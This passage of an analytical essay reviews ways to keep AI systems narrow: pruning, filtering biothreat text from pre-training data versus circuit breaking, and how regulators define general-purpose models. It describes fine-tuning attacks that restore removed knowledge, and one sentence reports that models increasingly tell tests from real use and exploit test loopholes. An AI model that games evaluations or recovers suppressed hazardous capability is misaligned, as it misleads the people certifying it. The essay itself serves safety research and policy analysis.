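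Deleting units at random worked about as well as deleting the ones with the least effect on Python, once the pruned model had trained a little more. The model apparently had no separate set of Python units to keep. The researchers tested the pruned digit and language models only on the tasks they wanted to preserve, so nobody knows what else those models could still do. The experiments are therefore better evidence that pruning can make systems efficient than that it can make them safe.

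Michaud and colleagues connect these difficulties to uncertainty about how language models work. If a model's breadth comes from a large collection of separate skills, engineers should eventually be able to extract the ones they want. If it comes from a single algorithm used for every task, a narrow system may never be as good as a broad one, even at the task it was built for.

### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

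The counting program had no information about the letter C because its training string didn't contain one. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to create the same kind of gap in a language model. They removed text related to biological threats from the pre-training data, then tested whether the model lacked that knowledge and whether anyone could restore it.

Their filter had two stages. A program first searched every document for terms from a list and kept the more than 90% that contained at most one. A small language model trained on examples from experts then judged the rest. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training. A stricter version skipped the second stage and removed every document with two or more of the terms, about 8% of the main training text. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights on filtered and unfiltered text,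 keeping the network design and amount of text the same.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models' knowledge with a public set of questions that serves as a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46%, compared with 25% expected from guessing, so the researchers dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a harder test in which the model rated each possible answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on this test. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of common sense, reading comprehension and 53 subjects outside biology.

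The main comparison was with *circuit breaking*, which leaves the training text alone and later trains the model so that hazardous subjects scramble its internal activity. Both methods gave low scores at first, but they held up very differently:

| What the researchers did to the model | Filtered text | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned it on ordinary encyclopedia articles | No change | Knowledge soon returned |
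| Fine-tuned it on the hazardous subject | Substantial resistance for up to 10,000 steps | Gave way far sooner |
| Put a passage containing the answer in the prompt | Answered well | Mostly failed to use the passage |
| Fine-tuned it and supplied the passage | Answered well | Answered well |

Combining the two methods protected against more kinds of attack than either alone, but the last row stayed the same.

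The third row shows that filtering kept the model from learning certain facts during training but didn't reduce its ability to learn from a passage in the prompt and answer questions about it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company that keeps its weights private could use this ability by connecting the model to a database of sensitive biology for trusted users only.

The 10,000 steps in the second row are impressive compared with earlier methods, which usually failed within a few hundred. They aren't many in absolute terms, because someone who can run a hundred steps of fine-tuning can run thousands more at little extra cost. O'Brien and colleagues think good data would be harder to obtain, since even the stand-in questions and texts reportedly cost more than $200,000 to create. They also worked with small models that were not competitive with others of their size, so the results may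 not carry over to much larger ones.

Filtering training data seems to work better for removing knowledge than for removing behavioral tendencies. Other researchers who removed toxic text from training data found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents, whereas rudeness doesn't depend on any particular knowledge.

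### What a test of one system cannot rule out

The filtered and circuit-broken models looked similar until someone trained them further. This is a general problem for anyone who wants to certify that a system lacks an ability. Let w be the system's weights and let w′(d) be its weights after further training on some data d. Then

score(w) ≤ the highest score(w′(d)) over every d that someone could afford to use

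The inequality holds because "no further training" is one of the options. Testing the released system therefore gives a minimum for how capable it could be after further training. Testers can raise that minimum by fine-tuning the system themselves, but they can't try every method and dataset. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own attacks, and expect that different ones would extract more capability.

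The gap between the two sides of the inequality can be large. Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes an increasing share of recent progress to techniques applied after pre-training. Some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples generated by stronger models. Even the left side has become harder to measure, because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests.

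A failed test reveals even less about the learning procedure. O'Brien and colleagues used the same procedure throughout, and it produced a model with knowledge of the biology when the text was unfiltered.

An upper limit on what a model can do has to come from something other than test scores. A network with one megabyte of weights can't store a gigabyte of unrelated facts, however long it trains, although a user could still supply some of them in a prompt. AlphaZero's chess network has no outputs for words, so nobody can teach it to write without rebuilding part of it. The most practical limit is access to the weights, because a company that keeps them private controls all further training. It gives up that control permanently if it publishes them.

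### How laws define generality

The European Union's AI Act defines a *general-purpose AI model* mostly by what the trained system can do. According to *General-purpose AI models*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the model must display "significant generality" and competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Developers must also be able to build it into many different products. The definition applies however a company markets the model, so a firm could not avoid the rules by selling a broad language model as a translator. It excludes models that companies use only for research or prototyping before release.

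The definition also mentions training on a large amount of data with *self-supervision*, in which the correct answers come from the data itself, as when a network learns to predict the next word in a text. But the EU AI Act gives this only as an example of how a developer might make such a model. *Recital 97*, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, confirms that the definition should be based on the model's key functional characteristics.

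"Significant generality" is hard to apply without a list of tasks, so officials have turned to things they can count. Another recital, quoted in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, proposes counting a model as general if it has at least a billion weights and was trained with self-supervision on a large amount of data. The FAQ also summarises two indicators that the Commission added in guidelines of July 2025. The model's training should have used more than 10^23 arithmetic operations, and the model should be able to generate language, or images or video from text.

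For a language model, a common rule of thumb is

training operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* describes two worked examples from the guidelines. A language model with 3.8 billion weights was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 3.8 billion × 3.3 trillion, or 7.5 × 10^22, operations. That is just under the threshold. Another model had only one billion weights but was trained for much longer, using 6.5 × 10^23 operations, which put it above the threshold.

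The recital would count both models as general. Both would also have exceeded the threshold in the Commission's earlier proposal, which Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two texts, gives as 10^22. When the threshold changed, the larger model fell below it, although its capabilities had not changed.

This fault is less serious because the number is only an indicator, not the definition. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that a model below the threshold can still count as general and one above it may not, depending on its "significant generality". The guidelines don't define that phrase, so hard cases still depend on deciding what counts as general, which the number was supposed to settle.

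CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* describes a second threshold, at 10^25 operations, that helps identify general-purpose models that pose a *systemic risk* and brings further duties. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* still includes the 2025 guidelines, alongside 2026 guidelines on other parts of the Act.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, uses a different mix of criteria. It defines a *foundation model* as one that is trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. These conditions concern the training data, the developer's aim and what the model could be adapted to do. None of them directly requires that the model already does many things well. The law's main duties apply only to foundation models trained with more than 10^26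 operations, which it calls frontier models.

#### Chess, small language models and proteins

Suppose a company trains a chess network with 10^24 operations, ten times the Commission's line. The definitions give these results for it and for three other models:

| Model | AI Act's definition | Commission's two indicators | SB 53's foundation model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess network, 10^24 operations | No | Compute yes, output no | No |
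| Language model, 3.8 billion weights | Probably yes | Compute no, output yes | Yes, but not a frontier model |
| Language model, 1 billion weights | Probably yes | Both yes | Yes, but not a frontier model |
| AlphaFold 3 | Unclear | Output no | Probably not |

The chess network is easy to classify because every definition includes a criterion besides computing power. A rule based on compute alone would have classified the chess network as more general than either language model. Technology's Legal Edge mentions weather models as a similar case that the guidelines would probably exclude.

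The output indicator is also imperfect. A company could train a language-model design on written records of chess games to produce moves as text. Both indicators would then point to a general-purpose model, though it could only play chess. PPC Land reports that the guidelines avoid this result by excluding models that can do only narrow tasks, which again requires judging what the model can do.

AlphaFold 3 is harder to classify. Bengio and colleagues count it as general-purpose, but that depends on treating its various molecular predictions as separate tasks. A larger successor trained with more than 10^23 operations would still not meet the Commission's indicators, because it would produce molecular structures instead of language or images. This matters if the purpose of regulation is to prevent harm, since a biology model can be risky even if it can't generate language.

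#### Whether generality is a good target

Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, argue that laws should mostly regulate uses instead of general models. The same model can screen job applicants, write children's stories and draft legal documents. Discrimination is the main worry in the first use, unsuitable content in the second, and invented facts or leaked secrets in the third. These uses share little more than the size of the model and the computing power behind it, and neither predicts any particular harm. A rule for the whole model will therefore tend to cover many uses but require little of substance.

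They also explain why older methods of oversight don't transfer well. A regulator can test a hiring program on past cases with known outcomes, because the program has one purpose and a limited range of inputs. A language model has many purposes and accepts a wide range of inputs, so testers measure broad abilities such as reasoning, and those scores may be poor predictors of how it performs in a particular office. Some legislators have overlooked this difference. A New Mexico bill, HB 60, defined AI broadly enough to cover systems that generate content, but required disclosure of the "factors in the data" behind an output. That requirement makes sense for a credit score based on income and age, but very little sense for a generated essay.

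The argument is persuasive for harms that arise in a particular use, but weaker for harms that someone has to prevent before any use begins. Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can't recall the copies, and a rule about uses won't stop a person who already intends to break the law. A rule about the model can at least apply before release.

Wang and colleagues also distinguish the two kinds of system, largely by the learning procedure. They treat a system as general-purpose if its developers used self-supervision and did not also train it for any specific task. The chess model trained on written games meets the first condition, though its makers would say they were training it for chess. Gato poses the opposite problem, because its developers deliberately trained it on 604 specific tasks. Wang and colleagues accept that some self-supervised systems serve one purpose. Because they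 define the category by how developers train a system, they have to make exceptions whenever a system's abilities don't match its training.

### Proposals to prefer specialised systems

Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, wants governments to stop the development of superhuman general AI and encourage what he calls *Tool AI*. He sees the greatest danger in systems that combine high autonomy, wide generality and superior intelligence. Their developers would face *strict liability*, so they would have to pay for harm even if nobody could prove them at fault. A developer could escape strict liability by showing that a system is weak, narrow, passive or safe. He would also cap training at 10^27 operations and separately limit the speed at which a system may run.

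His plan sorts systems into tiers by how many of the three properties they have:

| Strong properties | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Nothing |
| One | Nothing | Possibly a *safety case*, a documented argument that the risk is acceptable |
| Two | Registration | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| All three | Approval of a safety plan | Guarantees about control, including an off-switch that nobody can remove |

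Exceeding either cap would put a system in a fifth tier, which Aguirre would prohibit until countries agreed to lift the limit.

His examples of these properties show how easy it is to confuse the two kinds of generality. He lists GPT-4 and MuZero as strongly general and AlphaFold as not. MuZero is a successor to AlphaZero that learns games without being given the rules. Its learning procedure works on many games, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each one, and a network trained on chess can only play chess. He also lists MuZero as strong in intelligence, and GPT-4 as strong in neither intelligence nor autonomy. His tiers would therefore require registration and audits for a program that plays board games, but not for GPT-4. Classifying each trained network separately would easily fix this mistake, but a regulator who copied the list would repeat it.

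Narrowness is also a poor guide to danger in some fields. Aguirre notes that an expert virology system should probably go in a higher tier even if it is narrow and passive. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered model covers a wide range of subjects but not the hazardous one. A rule that rewarded narrowness alone would favour the virology system over the filtered model.

Aguirre acknowledges two further problems. Greatly increasing one of the three properties tends to increase the others, so it may be difficult to build a very capable general system that nobody can easily make autonomous. A fixed cap on computing power also becomes less restrictive as methods improve. He cites a finding that the computation needed to reach a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If advanced AI improved at that rate, a system that needed 10^27 operations would need only 10^26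 about two and a half years later. The authorities would have to keep lowering the cap to hold AI systems' abilities at the same level.

#### The engineering case

El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025), in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, draw on software engineering and the history of work to argue for a similar preference. They observe that a general practitioner has less freedom to operate on an eye than an ophthalmologist. By their account, lobbying led the AI Act to do the opposite, restricting some specialised models more than general ones.

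Several of their arguments concern security. Data from across the web are so varied that a malicious document is hard to spot. A model that accepts long prompts gives attackers more ways to manipulate it. Engineers usually build complex software from small modules, each with a clear specification and only the access it needs. SHA-256, a standard hash function, does one thing, and experts have been able to examine it for decades, more thoroughly than anyone can examine a chatbot.

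These are good reasons to limit what a system can access, but they don't always require narrow abilities. A company can run a broad model without internet access and check every output before acting on it. The argument about data is stronger, since filtering for a known subject, as O'Brien and colleagues did, may miss a document designed to look harmless.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues also answer a statistical argument for generality. *Stein's paradox* concerns someone who estimates three or more unrelated quantities from one noisy measurement each. If the noise has a variance of 1 and the k measurements are x₁ to x_k, shrinking them all by a common amount,

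new estimate = x × (1 − (k − 2) / (x₁² + … + x_k²))

gives a lower expected total squared error than using the measurements as they are, whatever the true values. Measurements of 3, 2 and 1 become about 2.79, 1.86 and 0.93. Estimating the quantities together beats estimating them separately, even if one is the price of tea and another the weight of a planet in suitable units.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues reply that the theorem does not account for the computation required and assumes that all the data are safe to use. One could add that it concerns only the total error across the estimates, so the estimate of any single quantity may get worse, which matters to a customer who needs only that one.

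Their economic arguments are less convincing. They cite the economist David Ricardo, who showed that a less productive country can still gain from trade, and help a more productive one, by concentrating on what it does relatively best. Ricardo's argument depends on the stronger party having limited time. A company that needs more of a broad model's time can start another copy, so the choice depends on whether the specialist costs less for each task.

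Their proposal's definition of generality can also misclassify large language models. They call a system general if outside users can ask it to do a large number of tasks, and measure this roughly by the number of functions it offers. A language model that offers only one function, predicting the next token, then counts as specialised, even though its users can get it to translate, write code or give legal advice. They concede that some functions are more general than others, but almost everything people care about in language models falls under that exception.

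They also admit that many tasks are extremely hard to specify, including translation, drafting emails and recommending content. Their case for modules is strongest where engineers can state exactly what a module should do, as with SHA-256, but people turned to broad language models largely for jobs that nobody could specify that precisely. Companies also have commercial reasons to prefer broad agents, so a government that wants specialised systems for these jobs would probably have to require or subsidise them.

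Such a rule would also need a definition of "narrow" that still holds after further training. Aguirre exempts passive systems only if they would remain passive after modest modification. His exemption for narrow systems lacks this condition and requires only that the developer designed and trained the system for a limited set of tasks. A pruned language model sold for writing Python might qualify, although Michaud and colleagues never checked what else their pruned model could do. Applying the modification condition to narrow systems too would close much of this gap. Developers would then have to try to restore the missing abilities before claiming the exemption, and regulators would have to decide how many steps of fine-tuning count as modest.
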